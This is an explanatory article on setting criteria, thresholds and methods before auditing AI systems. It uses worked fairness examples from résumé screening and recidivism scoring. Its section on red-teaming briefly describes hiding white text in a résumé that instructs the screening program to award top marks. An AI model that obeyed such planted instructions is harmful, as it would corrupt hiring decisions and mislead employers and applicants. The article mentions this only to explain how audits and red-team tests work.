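# Choosing Criteria and Methods Before Auditing an AI System

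## Audits and the decisions that come before them

An audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a documented assessment of whether the system, or the organisation behind it, meets stated criteria. The auditee is the organisation being audited. A criterion is a condition that evidence can show to be met or unmet. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the general international standard on auditing, similarly defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering objective evidence and judging how far the criteria are fulfilled. Under that standard, the criteria may come from law, contracts, industry standards or the organisation's own policies.

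Auditing is much older than computers, and Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, traces it through several fields. Modern financial auditing dates from 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts. Safety auditing, which grew out of the dangerous workplaces of the Industrial Revolution, checks whether a business follows its own policies and the law. Social scientists use the word for a kind of field experiment. In one from 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés that differed in the applicant's name, and those with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks. AI auditing borrows from all these traditions, which helps explain why people who call themselves AI auditors do such different work. Field experimenters choose what to look for, while financial auditors mostly apply rules that others wrote.

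### Audits and other kinds of assessment

A model evaluation measures some property of an AI system. If an employer uses a program to score résumés and decide who gets an interview, for example, the program's developer might run it on 5,000 old applications and report how often it scores the people the employer eventually hired above the rest. At this point, nobody has decided what result would be good enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses an AI system or the organisation operating it, and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. An audit can involve both. Its purpose is to assure somebody that the auditee's information is accurate or that the auditee meets the standards that apply to it.

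A risk or impact assessment identifies what could go wrong and who could be affected. The employer's staff might list the ways the program could harm applicants, ranking first the risk that it marks people down for career gaps caused by illness. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes risk assessments from external audits by their output. A risk assessment ends in an open-ended result, such as a prioritised list, while an external audit has to reach a definite outcome, such as a pass or a fail, that other people can act on.

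In red-teaming, testers try to make the system misbehave, for example by hiding white text in a résumé that instructs the program to give it top marks. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) treats this as one part of the wider testing and validation of a system, and recommends pairing it with other tests. A successful attack is good evidence of a weakness, but a failed attack is less reliable evidence that the system is strong, because the result depends on how hard and how cleverly the testers tried.

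Certification follows the audit. The body that audited the résumé program gives the employer a certificate to show to applicants and regulators. Lam and colleagues make this the last step of their procedure, and their certificate records whether the system passed its audit under the regulation in question.

There is still no agreed definition of "audit". *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses the word only for examinations of the technology and prefers "assurance" for work that also covers the organisation's processes, partly because "audit" suggests punishment after the fact. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit more broadly as any independent assessment of an identified target against articulated expectations, so long as its purpose is accountability. This definition includes investigations by journalists and campaigners but excludes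 academic studies of fairness or safety in the abstract, because they don't hold any particular party accountable.

### Who does the work, and how sure the conclusion is

An internal auditor works for the organization being audited, in a function separate from the team that built the system. An external auditor is an independent outsider. In a collaborative audit, outsiders work with the organization's own staff. Pymetrics, whose software recommends job candidates to employers, took part in a collaborative audit in 2020. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, reports the results. Four of the paper's authors were from Northeastern University and four were from pymetrics.

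Internal auditors can see more, but their employer gains if the result is good. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022) draws on earlier work in citing this as a reason to doubt internal audits. Birhane and colleagues point out that external auditors with no formal tie to the auditee often struggle to get the information they need for a thorough audit.

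Papers on auditing define "internal," "external" and "third-party" differently, which can mislead anyone comparing audit reports. If the developer of the résumé program chooses and pays a consulting firm to audit it, Birhane and colleagues would call the firm an internal auditor because it has a contract with the auditee. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) classes the firm as external, and reserves "third-party" for auditors whom the auditee does not hire, such as regulators and journalists. Lam and colleagues would accept it as external only with rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) adds that some people use "external" and "third party" interchangeably. A reader who sees "external audit" on a cover page therefore still needs to find out who paid the auditor and under what terms.

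A conclusion also has a level of assurance, which is how much confidence it is supposed to give. ISAE 3000, the international standard accountants use for this, defines two levels, as set out in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2022). For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion that the program met the criterion. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether they found anything that suggests a material error.

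For the résumé program, limited assurance might rest on interviews with the hiring team and a look at the developer's quarterly figures. Reasonable assurance would more likely require the auditor to recompute those figures from the application logs and test whether the developer's internal checks work. ISAE 3000 assigns no percentage to either level, and even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because auditors sample and use judgement. (Brundage and colleagues propose a separate four-level scale for the developers of the most capable AI.) Under ISAE 3000, a criterion unsuitable for reasonable assurance is also unsuitable for limited assurance, so choosing the lower level lets the auditor gather less evidence but does not justify a vaguer criterion.

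### From a framework to a conclusion

An audit framework is a published set of topics, steps or requirements meant for use in many audits. Because it has to fit many systems, it often contains sentences that can't be tested as written. The table uses invented figures to show how an auditor gets from one such sentence, about the résumé program, to a conclusion.

| Link | The sentence at that link |
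|---|---|
| Framework | The program treats women and men fairly. |
| Criterion | The program selects women for interview at a rate close to the men's rate. |
| Threshold | The program selects women at no less than four-fifths of the men's rate. |
| Method | In a count of every application from the past year, the program selects women at no less than four-fifths of the men's rate. |
| Evidence | In that count, the program selected 120 of 400 women and 120 of 400 men, a ratio of 1.00. |
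| Conclusion | The program met the criterion over the past year. |

The threshold in the third row comes from the four-fifths rule in the US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The rule divides a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate and treats a result below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination. Birhane and colleagues use it as their example of a precise standard, at the opposite extreme from a bare list of principles.

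Most of the judgement goes into the step from the first row to the second. "Fairly" could instead have been defined as rejecting qualified women and qualified men at the same rate, and the auditor might then have drawn a different conclusion from the logs. An auditor could also decide that fairness is the wrong place to begin. *An External Stability Audit Framework* examines stability rather than bias, the usual subject of hiring audits, on the ground that a tool with unstable results cannot validly measure anyone.

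The method row also leaves open who does the counting. The auditor can do it, which Lam and colleagues call direct assessment, or can check the quality and truth of the auditee's count, which they call indirect verification. They think direct assessment protects better against rubber-stamping, but they base their own procedure on indirect verification because it is more efficient and because auditors who run the tests themselves may be too close to them to judge them.

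### The order of work

Birhane and colleagues describe the usual sequence of an audit, as of 2024, in four stages, though not every audit goes through all of them. In harms discovery, the auditor identifies the target, the people it may affect and the kind of harm to look for. In standards identification, the auditor names the expectations the target will be held to. Performance analysis is the testing itself, using any mix of quantitative and qualitative methods. In communication and advocacy, the results are taken to the auditee, regulators or the public. This scheme condenses a seven-stage version from *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), which Ojewale, Steed and colleagues derived from 390 audit tools and interviews with 35 practitioners.

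The first two stages fall before testing, and so do more decisions than their names suggest. By the time anyone opens the résumé program's logs, somebody should have settled

- which harms matter, and which parts, uses and period of the system are in scope;
- the criteria and their thresholds;
- the methods, and the level of assurance they have to support;
- who will do the work.

ISO arranges its guidance in roughly this order, with objectives, scope and criteria first, then auditing methods, then team selection, all before the clause on conducting the audit. ISAE 3000 is stricter. It requires auditors to determine that suitable criteria exist before accepting the job, and to consider withdrawing if the criteria later turn out to be unsuitable. The procedure of Lam and colleagues starts with scoping, moves on to collecting and verifying the auditee's documents, and ends with a published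 report and a certificate. It depends on a finished list of criteria, because the auditee submits its documents in response to that list.

The same decisions come before testing whether an audit takes place before a system's release, during a redesign, or years into its use.

### Two auditors and one program

ISO intends its principles to let auditors who work independently reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances. They can do so only if they apply the same criteria. In an example from ISAE 3000, two assessors measure customer satisfaction at the same business differently. One counts the complaints resolved to the customer's satisfaction, and the other counts repeat purchases within three months.

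Audits of the résumé program can reach very different answers. The auditor in the table above pooled all applications and found a ratio of 1.00. A second auditor, equally competent and using the same logs, requires the program to satisfy the four-fifths rule for each job separately.

| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 60 of 200 (30%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 0.50 |
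| Customer support | 60 of 200 (30%) | 105 of 300 (35%) | 1.17 |
| Both jobs | 120 of 400 (30%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 1.00 |

The first auditor passes the program and the second fails it, though both counted correctly. Most of the women applied for the support job, where the program slightly favoured them, so their results offset the engineering result in the total. Better data or more careful testing would not settle the disagreement, because it is about how the program should treat a woman who applies for an engineering job.

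The mechanism in the table seems to have affected audits of pymetrics. According to a blog post by Classet, a recruiting-technology company, a Stanford-led team analysed 4.1 million applications that the pymetrics software had screened for 156 employers. The vendor's own audits averaged all jobs together and showed no bias, but checking each position separately revealed a problem in roughly one in ten. The exact figures deserve some caution because Classet is summarising the research second-hand and has a commercial interest in the subject.

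The 2020 Northeastern audit used another criterion. *Algorithm Audits*, a page by the auditors, describes the main question as whether the company's source code implemented the four-fifths rule in the way its documentation described. A program can pass that test and still fall below four-fifths for a particular job if its applicants differ from the people in the data the company used to check its model.

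Under the job-by-job criterion, a role with a dozen applicants can miss the four-fifths mark by chance, so an auditor who applies the rule to hundreds of small roles will report some meaningless failures. The job-by-job criterion is therefore not automatically the right one. Auditors need to justify any criterion by the purpose of the audit and the harm it is meant to catch.

Auditors often have to justify their criteria and methods themselves. Ojewale and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 152 practitioners in which only 7% used a standardised framework for their overall audit protocol. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed 58 documents on audits that look at how an AI system's parts and surroundings work together. Nearly two-thirds of the documents proposed their own approach instead of applying an existing one, which produced more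 than 28 distinct approaches. The review covers only one part of the field and ends in 2024, but Lam and colleagues, who carry out audits commercially, also report that regulations call for audits and leave auditors to work out how to perform them. What should guide the choice of criteria, thresholds, methods and auditors when the framework does not?

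## What makes a criterion fit to audit against

Accountants have a general test of whether a criterion is fit to use. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard for their work from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), lists five characteristics of a suitable criterion. The table applies them to the résumé program, using invented examples. The intended user is an employer who wants to know whether the program treats applicants fairly.

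| Characteristic | Meaning | A criterion that has it | A criterion that lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The result helps the intended users make a decision. | The program rejects qualified women and qualified men at the same rate. | The program reads at least 50 résumés a second. |
| Completeness | The result omits nothing that is likely to affect that decision. | Selection rates count every application, including files the program could not open. | Selection rates count only the applications that the program scored. |
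| Reliability | Different auditors get reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. | When the program reads the same file twice, its two scores differ by no more than one point. | The program gives appropriate weight to career gaps. |
| Neutrality | The result is free from bias. | The developer reports selection rates for the whole year. | The developer reports selection rates for whichever quarter it prefers. |
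| Understandability | The intended users can understand the result. | From equal numbers of applicants, the program selects at least 80 women for every 100 men. | The log odds ratio for selection by sex lies between −0.3 and 0.3. |

A criterion can have one characteristic and lack another. The first example in the table is relevant, but two auditors could disagree about which applicants were qualified, so it is not yet reliable. A criterion must have all five characteristics, though the auditor judges how much weight to give each in a particular audit.

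Relevance, completeness and understandability depend on who will use the result, so the auditor has to identify those users first. An employer choosing between two programs needs different facts from an applicant whom one of them rejected. The IAASB warns that criteria a regulator requires may not suit a wider group of readers. It also requires that the criteria be available to the intended users, for instance in the audit report.

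A criterion can include a number and a deadline and still be unreliable. In an example from the IAASB's *Non-Authoritative Guidance on Applying ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2021), a health regulator asks hospitals what percentage of patients in a follow-up programme received "an appropriate care package within 7 days" of leaving hospital. Two hospitals could honestly report very different percentages for the same care, because the criterion doesn't define "appropriate", "care package" or what event counts as discharge. It also doesn't specify whether the seven days are calendar days or 24-hour periods, or which year's figures include a patient who leaves in late December.

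The regulator in that example had followed a transparent process. Auditors may normally presume that criteria from law or recognised expert bodies are suitable, but not when there are signs of a problem like this one. In AI auditing, they can seldom rely on that presumption anyway. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, reports that most AI criteria are still written for a single engagement, so the individual auditor has to show that they are suitable. Brown, who works for the audit firm BABL AI, regards the shortage of good technical criteria as the field's main bottleneck.

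ISAE 3000 was not designed around AI. Esther Mallowah, head of technology policy at the accountancy body ICAEW, thinks auditors can apply it to AI but that it is debatable whether it is sufficient. A newer standard replaces ISAE 3000 from 15 December 2026, but only for sustainability reporting, according to the IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance* (2025).

### From "fair" to a threshold

"The system shall be fair" fails the reliability test. Brown uses nearly the same sentence as an example of a claim that nobody can audit. Lam and colleagues require a criterion to let an auditor reach an unambiguous opinion from evidence they can get during the audit.

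| Step | Wording | What somebody had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | The system shall be fair. | |
| Requirement | The program shall not disadvantage women when it selects applicants for interview. | Whom to protect, and in which decision |
| Criterion | For each job, the program selects women at a rate close to the men's rate. | What counts as a disadvantage, and whether to pool the jobs |
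| Sub-criterion | An applicant counts as selected when the program puts them on the recruiter's shortlist. | Which event to count |
| Threshold | In every job with at least 100 female and 100 male applicants, the women's rate is at least four-fifths of the men's rate. | How large a gap to tolerate, and which jobs are too small to judge |

The definition of "selected" can decide the result of a hiring audit. Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply for a job and the program shortlists 60 of each. Recruiters then interview all 60 men but only 40 of the women. If "selected" means shortlisted, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 1.00 and the program passes. If it means interviewed, the rates are 20% for women and 30% for men, and the program fails with a ratio of 0.67. The first definition covers only the software, while the second also includes what recruiters do with its output.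 An audit might reasonably examine either. Lam and colleagues' criteria for New York's law on hiring tools include a sub-criterion that requires the auditee to justify the outcome it counts.

An auditor can calculate from selection data that the ratio is 0.85, but setting the threshold for an acceptable ratio requires a judgement about how much inequality to tolerate, which data cannot settle. An auditor who borrows the four-fifths figure from the US guidelines is relying on someone else's judgement, which is defensible if the auditor says so in the report.

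Each step also leaves out some concerns. Someone who cares mostly about disabled applicants, or about the chance to appeal a rejection, could accept the principle but find that the requirement doesn't address their concern. The IAASB allows an auditor to assess only those aspects of a subject that have suitable criteria, but the report may then need to make clear that it does not cover the whole subject. An auditor who has tested the last row of the table should therefore report on selection rates for women and men rather than declare the program fair.

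An auditee can also choose a definition that suits it. The IAASB gives the example of a company that claims to make "healthy food for children". The claim becomes testable once the company defines healthy food as containing less than a stated weight of salt and of sugar per 100 grams. It could still mislead parents if those limits did not match accepted norms, or if the company did not mention an unhealthy range it also sells. A developer that calls its program fair because the ratio exceeds 0.5 would likewise be choosing a definition that suits it.

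### The four parts of a testable claim

For technical properties, an auditor can check the wording of a criterion by looking for four parts. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, a study based on published research and a survey of practitioners, set them out for robustness, which is a system's ability to keep behaving acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change. A robustness claim has to identify

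- the object, meaning the model, component or whole system under assessment;
- the behaviour that it should maintain;
- the conditions under which it should maintain it;
- the acceptance threshold.

Their example is the claim that an image classifier keeps a stated minimum accuracy when the test images contain Gaussian noise of a stated severity. Gaussian noise is random variation in the brightness of each pixel, mostly small and occasionally large, like the grain in a photograph taken in poor light. With invented figures, the claim might read: "Version 3 of the classifier labels at least 90% of the test images correctly when the noise has a standard deviation of 20 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255."

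Leaving out any part makes the claim much less useful. Without the threshold, a result of 87% is neither a pass nor a fail. Without the severity, the developer can add noise so faint that any classifier would still work. If the claim doesn't name its object, a reader may mistake a result about the model for one about the whole product, including the camera and the software that compresses its pictures. Owotogbe and colleagues point out that failures can come from interactions between components, so a test of the model alone may not support a conclusion about the system.

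The conditions also limit what a pass means. A classifier that copes with noise may still fail in fog or when the lighting changes, so each of those needs its own test. Published evaluations differ in how severe the changes are, what data they use and what counts as a pass, so two products that passed a "robustness test" may have passed very different tests. A pass can also go out of date when the model changes or when the data it receives in use changes.

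The same check works on the résumé program. "The program is robust to formatting" includes neither a condition nor a threshold. A testable version would require the file reader and scoring model together (the object) to give an applicant a stable score (the behaviour) when the same résumé arrives as a PDF and as a Word file (the conditions), with the two scores differing by at most two points in 99% of pairs (the threshold).

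### A precise measure of the wrong thing

A claim can have all four parts and still be about the wrong property. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Suppose the employer wants to know whether the résumé program recognises people who would do the job well. The developer takes 5,000 old applications, 250 of which led to a hire, and finds that the program scores a hired applicant above a rejected one 91% of the time. The margin of error is under three percentage points, and the agreed threshold was 85%.

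This result is precise, and another auditor could reproduce it exactly, but it measures agreement with the recruiters who made the old decisions. If those recruiters favoured graduates of two or three universities, a program that learned to do the same would score very well. Adding another 50,000 applications judged by the same recruiters would shrink the margin of error, but the result would still only measure agreement with them. Nobody knows how the 4,750 rejected applicants would have performed, because they were never hired.

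*Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, recommends that evaluators first decide why they are testing, then define precisely what they want to measure, and only then choose tasks and metrics, with a reason that connects each choice to the definition. Evaluators should also state whether the test is meant to predict a real-world outcome. The guidance concerns automated tests of language models, but the same order makes sense for the résumé program. An auditor who had written down "does the job well" before looking at the available data would have noticed that hiring records don't show how well people do the job.

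The auditor then has two honest options. One is to find a better measure, such as supervisors' ratings of new staff after a year, though these cover only the people the employer hired, and supervisors have biases too. The other is to keep the 91% figure and narrow the claim to "the program reproduces the recruiters' past choices". This claim is true and may be useful, but less so to an employer who hoped to improve on those choices.

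Even a well-defined property may need different metrics for different purposes. The same guidance notes that one business may want a hiring tool that misses few strong candidates, while another may want one that lets few weak candidates through. For the first business, the auditor should measure the share of strong applicants the tool selects, and for the second, the share of selected applicants who are strong. A tool that shortlists nearly everyone does well on the first measure and badly on the second.

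### Two fairness criteria that cannot both be met

Two criteria can each be reasonable even when no system can satisfy both. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) describe the dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in US criminal justice to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica examined false positive rates, the share of non-reoffenders who are labelled high-risk, and found racial disparities that suggested discrimination against Black defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the tool was calibrated across groups, meaning that defendants with the same risk rating reoffended at the same rate whatever their race. The paper shows an auditing tool supporting each side's claim under that side's definition of fairness.

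The invented figures below show how both sides can be right. The two groups differ in their base rate, which is the share of people who reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 100 |
| People who reoffend (base rate) | 50 (50%) | 30 (30%) |
| Labelled high-risk | 75 | 25 |
| Reoffenders among those labelled high-risk | 45 of 75 (60%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
| Labelled low-risk | 25 | 75 |
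| Reoffenders among those labelled low-risk | 5 of 25 (20%) | 15 of 75 (20%) |
| Labelled high-risk among those who do not reoffend | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |

The tool is calibrated because, in both groups, people labeled high-risk have a 60% chance of reoffending and people labeled low-risk have a 20% chance. Yet among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are about four times as likely to be labeled high-risk as those in group B.

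The developer cannot equalise the false positive rates without letting at least one label mean different things in the two groups. If both labels keep the same meaning, group A's overall rate of 50% must be a mixture of the 60% and 20% rates, which requires 75 people labelled high-risk and 25 labelled low-risk. Group B's overall rate of 30% requires 25 labelled high-risk and 75 labelled low-risk. The base rates therefore determine how many people get each label, and the false positive rates follow. With two labels and different base rates, the conflict disappears only if nobody labelled high-risk turns out to be harmless, and real tools are not that accurate.

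If an audit requires both calibration and equal false positive rates, every realistic system will fail it, so a failure won't distinguish one system from another. The auditor has to choose between them before testing. A judge who reads a risk label wants it to mean the same for every defendant, which favours calibration. A defendant who would not reoffend cares about the chance of being wrongly labelled high risk, which favours equal false positive rates. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about mathematical definitions of fairness and that whoever writes audit standards has to deal with that disagreement. A sensible way is to make one of the two the pass-or-fail criterion, explain whose interest it protects, and report the other figure beside it.

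Base rates may also be misleading. If the records count arrests, and police arrest people in group A more readily for the same conduct, then part of the difference between 50% and 30% comes from policing. This is another problem of construct validity, here in the data that both fairness criteria rely on.

### Whether every criterion needs a number

Some writers think auditors should insist on measurable criteria. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that auditing needs a quantifiable specification, because they want auditors to monitor systems continuously after release and estimate the risk that a system is breaking its limits. They observe that fairness at least has the four-fifths rule, whereas much work on AI safety assumes that people will know unsafe behaviour when they see it. *AI assessments*, a paper by the accountancy body ACCA and the accounting firm EY, lists "measurable" among the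 qualities of suitable criteria and warns that vague or subjective criteria can in some cases make it difficult to provide any assurance. Numbers also make it easier to compare systems and harder for a friendly auditor to be lenient.

People who need a number tend to audit whatever already has one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes this effect in automated testing, where choosing to score by machine favours properties that machines can score and stand-ins for the property of real interest. It advises evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. For the résumé program, selection rates are easy to compute. An audit is much more likely to leave out whether a recruiter feels free to overrule the program, or whether a rejected applicant can get a person to look again, though these may matter just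 as much to the applicant.

This is a good objection to requiring numbers, but it doesn't justify vague criteria. "Measurable" is not among ISAE 3000's five characteristics, and the standard refers throughout to measuring or evaluating. The IAASB applies the same five tests to criteria in words as to criteria in numbers, and expects equally rigorous evidence for both. The IAASB also distinguishes factual statements from subjective ones. "An audit committee comprised of non-executive directors was established in the year" contains no measurement, but an auditor can check it against the minutes and the list of directors. "We have successfully implemented flexible working" is subjective, because people will disagree about what counts as success.

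One criterion from Lam and colleagues is that the person or group accountable for bias risks must have influence over changes to the product. An auditor can check this by looking for evidence in a committee's charter, internal policies and interviews. "Influence" is a little loose, but an auditor could tighten it by requiring that the committee be able to stop a release and asking for the record of one it stopped or changed.

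Qualitative criteria need particular care in specifying what has to be true. The IAASB gives the example of a company that reports a policy of giving customers a high standard of service. The criterion might require that the policy exists, that staff follow it, or that it works. The same ambiguity affects a rule that a person reviews the résumé program's rejections. The criterion might require that the employer has such a rule, that recruiters open the files rather than click "confirm" every four seconds, or that the reviews correct the program's mistaken rejections. Finding the rule in the employer's handbook is evidence only for the first of these.

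ISAE 3000 rules out "vague descriptions of expectations or judgments of an individual's experiences" as criteria, so "applicants feel respected" cannot be used as written. An auditor could ask applicants a fixed set of questions and set a passing threshold for the answers, but this risks measuring something narrower than respect. Otherwise, the auditor can describe what applicants said in a part of the report that gives no pass or fail result, and tell the reader that the conclusion does not cover it.

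## What published frameworks settle and what they leave open

An auditor of the résumé program can draw on frameworks published by governments, standards bodies and researchers, which list what a careful developer or auditor should examine. Working from one makes the auditor less likely to overlook privacy, for example, or what happens when the program fails. Most frameworks are much less definite about what to measure and what result would be good enough.

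The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes one of the best-known frameworks, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). It is a voluntary guide to managing AI risks for organisations of any size and in any sector, and it names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety and fairness. Its practical part, the *AI RMF Core* (2023), divides the work into four functions: governing how the organisation handles risk, mapping the setting in which a system will operate and the harms it could cause there, measuring those risks, and managing them. Under each function, the Core lists outcomes that the organisation should reach.

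### Reading NIST's outcomes as audit criteria

One outcome in NIST's framework is that the organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. Suppose the résumé program's developer finds that the program selects women at half the rate of men, and records the figure. The developer has achieved this outcome as fully as a competitor whose program selects women and men at equal rates. The developer should then respond to the risk under the "manage" function, but NIST does not specify how large a gap calls for a response.

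The outcome on safety does include a limit. The organisation should show that the system's "residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". Risk tolerance is an organisation's readiness to bear a risk in pursuit of its objectives, and NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe" it. Organisations should take their limits from law or sector rules where these set them, and otherwise "define reasonable risk tolerance". An auditor can check that a hospital wrote down a tolerance for missed tumours and that its scanning software stays within it. A hospital that tolerates one missed tumour in five might pass this check as easily as one that tolerates one in fifty. The auditor could object that one in five is not "reasonable", but the framework gives no way to decide whether it is.

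The choice of tests is also open. NIST asks organisations to use "appropriate methods and metrics" and to consult domain experts, users and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". Read literally, this lets an organisation that tolerates more risk consult fewer people. In hiring, the developer or employer sets that tolerance, even though applicants bear much of the risk.

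Other outcomes are definite enough to audit. NIST asks the organisation to start measuring with the most significant risks, document any risk it will not or cannot measure, and test under conditions similar to those of actual use. The people who regularly reassess the system should include independent assessors or internal experts who were not its front-line developers. For example, if the developer tested the résumé program only on tidy sample files, but the employer mostly receives phone photographs of paper résumés, an auditor can report that the test conditions did not resemble actual use. These outcomes concern how the organisation works, so it could achieve all of them with a program that treats women badly.

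NIST warns that its list is not a checklist and lets organisations select the parts they want, which is reasonable for a guide to managing risk. But if a developer advertises that its program "passed an audit against the NIST framework", a reader would need to know which outcomes the auditor examined and whose risk tolerance the auditor applied to interpret the claim.

### Two documents written for assessors

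Galdon Clavell wrote *Checklist for AI Auditing* for auditors and for officials who inspect AI systems. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, commissioned the checklist and received it in January 2023. The checklist does not necessarily reflect the board's official position.

The auditor begins with a model card, a summary of the system's purpose, data and test results, and then moves on to a system map, which shows how the model fits into the surrounding software and the decision people make with it. The auditor then looks for places where bias could enter, from data collection to the effects of decisions on the world, and tests for it. An optional last step is an adversarial audit, in which the auditor gathers evidence from the outside, for example by creating fake user profiles.

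The checklist contains well over a hundred questions, many of them tied to an article of the EU's data protection law. Most ask whether the developer has defined, justified or documented something. Galdon Clavell asks whether the developer has set a threshold for deciding when a result is too far from what the developer expected, but does not propose a value. One question about the training data is "Has the sample size been verified as adequate?"

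The checklist is more specific about bias testing. The inspector should define the protected groups, test the system's output, examine the training data and apply fairness metrics. But "auditors have a choice of fairness definitions and metrics", and Galdon Clavell recommends starting with two simple ones, the difference between two groups' rates and the ratio between them. The invented figures below show how this choice can affect the result.

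| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse worker | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 0.83 |
| Management trainee | 5% | 3% | 2 points | 0.60 |

An auditor who applies the four-fifths rule to the ratio passes the program for the warehouse job and fails it for the trainee job. An auditor who allows a difference of up to five percentage points reaches the opposite conclusion for both jobs. Both auditors have followed the checklist. The ratio is probably the better choice for the trainee job, where a woman's chance of selection is little more than half a man's, but the auditor has to justify that choice without help from the checklist.

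NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) outlines a text that NIST plans to propose to standards bodies. It covers how an organisation should set objectives for testing, turn them into requirements and choose an approach. NIST plans one appendix that catalogues common test methods with their strengths and weaknesses, and another with worked examples, but it does not intend to prescribe methods.

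The table compares the three documents on the decisions that an auditor has to make before testing.

| Decision | NIST's risk framework | Galdon Clavell's checklist | NIST's testing outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Lists outcomes, mostly about process | Lists questions, mostly about whether something exists | Lists typical concerns, such as security and privacy |
| Thresholds | None; the organisation sets its own risk tolerance | None; asks whether the developer set any | None; requirements come from the organisation |
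| Methods | "Appropriate methods and metrics" | Names the main steps in bias testing; the auditor chooses the metrics | None required; plans a catalogue |
| Sampling | Asks for a record of whether data are representative; no sizes | Asks whether the training sample is "adequate"; no sizes | Names sampling as something to consider; no sizes |
| Whom to consult | Experts, users and affected communities, "as necessary" | Developers or implementers always; end users or affected people "in some cases" | "Interested parties" |
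| Team's skills | A diverse team, with assessors who did not build the system | Asks about the qualifications of the developer's staff, not the auditor's | Independent assessors with enough resources; suggests adapting social-science expertise |

None of the three sets a threshold or a sample size. They differ most on methods. The checklist at least specifies which kinds of test the inspector should run, and it is the only one that always requires interviews with the people who built or deployed the system.

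NIST's newer work takes the same approach. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (draft, August 2026) describes a four-stage method for building a customised assessment. The name plays on "decathlon" because the system goes through a series of events, each producing data on something the organisation wants to know. The organisation still has to supply the objectives. NIST also maintains an online collection of metrics and tools, but warns that listing a tool does not mean NIST has found it suitable.

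Vague wording matters more in a law with penalties. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as Owotogbe and colleagues describe it, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The article does not quantify that level, yet a provider that breaches its obligations under the Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. The National Law Review (2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amendment had postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

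### Auditors who combine several frameworks

If one framework leaves too much open, an auditor can try using several. For *Auditing Artificial Intelligence*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Sewandono (2023) interviewed auditors at a Dutch accountancy firm who did this. Their clients wanted outside assurance, mainly to manage their reputation and stakeholder relations. For each audit, the auditors collected questions from a range of frameworks into one list, but they had trouble recombining the questions and deciding which were relevant.

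An auditor of the résumé program might find a different question in each of three frameworks: whether a recruiter can overrule the program, whether recruiters are trained to use it, and whether there is "meaningful human oversight". The auditor then has to decide whether the third question repeats the first two or covers something more. Auditors of ordinary computer systems have less of this work because they can ask the client a predetermined list of questions and compare the answers with established standards.

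Sewandono found fourteen frameworks for auditing AI, including ones from NIST and the Institute of Internal Auditors, as well as SMACTR, a process for internal audits. Universities typically concentrated on particular aspects of trustworthy AI, while industry stressed that AI needs public trust to progress. Auditing bodies and regulators tended to write the most extensive frameworks. Sewandono also concluded that software dashboards that track a system's performance could cover the technical questions in an audit, but not questions that depend on context, such as those about human oversight.

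In the thesis, Sewandono proposes merging the fourteen frameworks into one general list under seven principles, then shortening it for each audit. The shortening method comes from corporate reporting on environmental and social matters, where a company assesses which topics are material enough to report. For an AI audit, people with a stake in the system rank the topics by importance, and the auditor keeps the questions on the highest-ranked topics.

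A mock audit tried this on Public Eye, a crowd-monitoring system used by the city of Amsterdam. Sewandono took the point of view of the people whose data the system processes, and frequent and occasional visitors were among those who provided the rankings. The result was a list of questions on privacy, transparency and fairness. The mock audit shows that an auditor can carry out the procedure, but not that the shorter list would catch the system's real faults. The ranking could miss a risk that visitors had never heard of, and a list from the city's point of view might well have given more weight to whether the crowd counts are accurate enough to prevent a crush.

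The interviews come from a single firm in 2023, so they cannot show how common these difficulties are. But whatever more interviews might show, merging frameworks only adds topics and removes duplicates, and each question stays as vague as it was in its original framework. For example, if all fourteen frameworks require an appropriate metric, the merged one will too.

### What practitioners agree on

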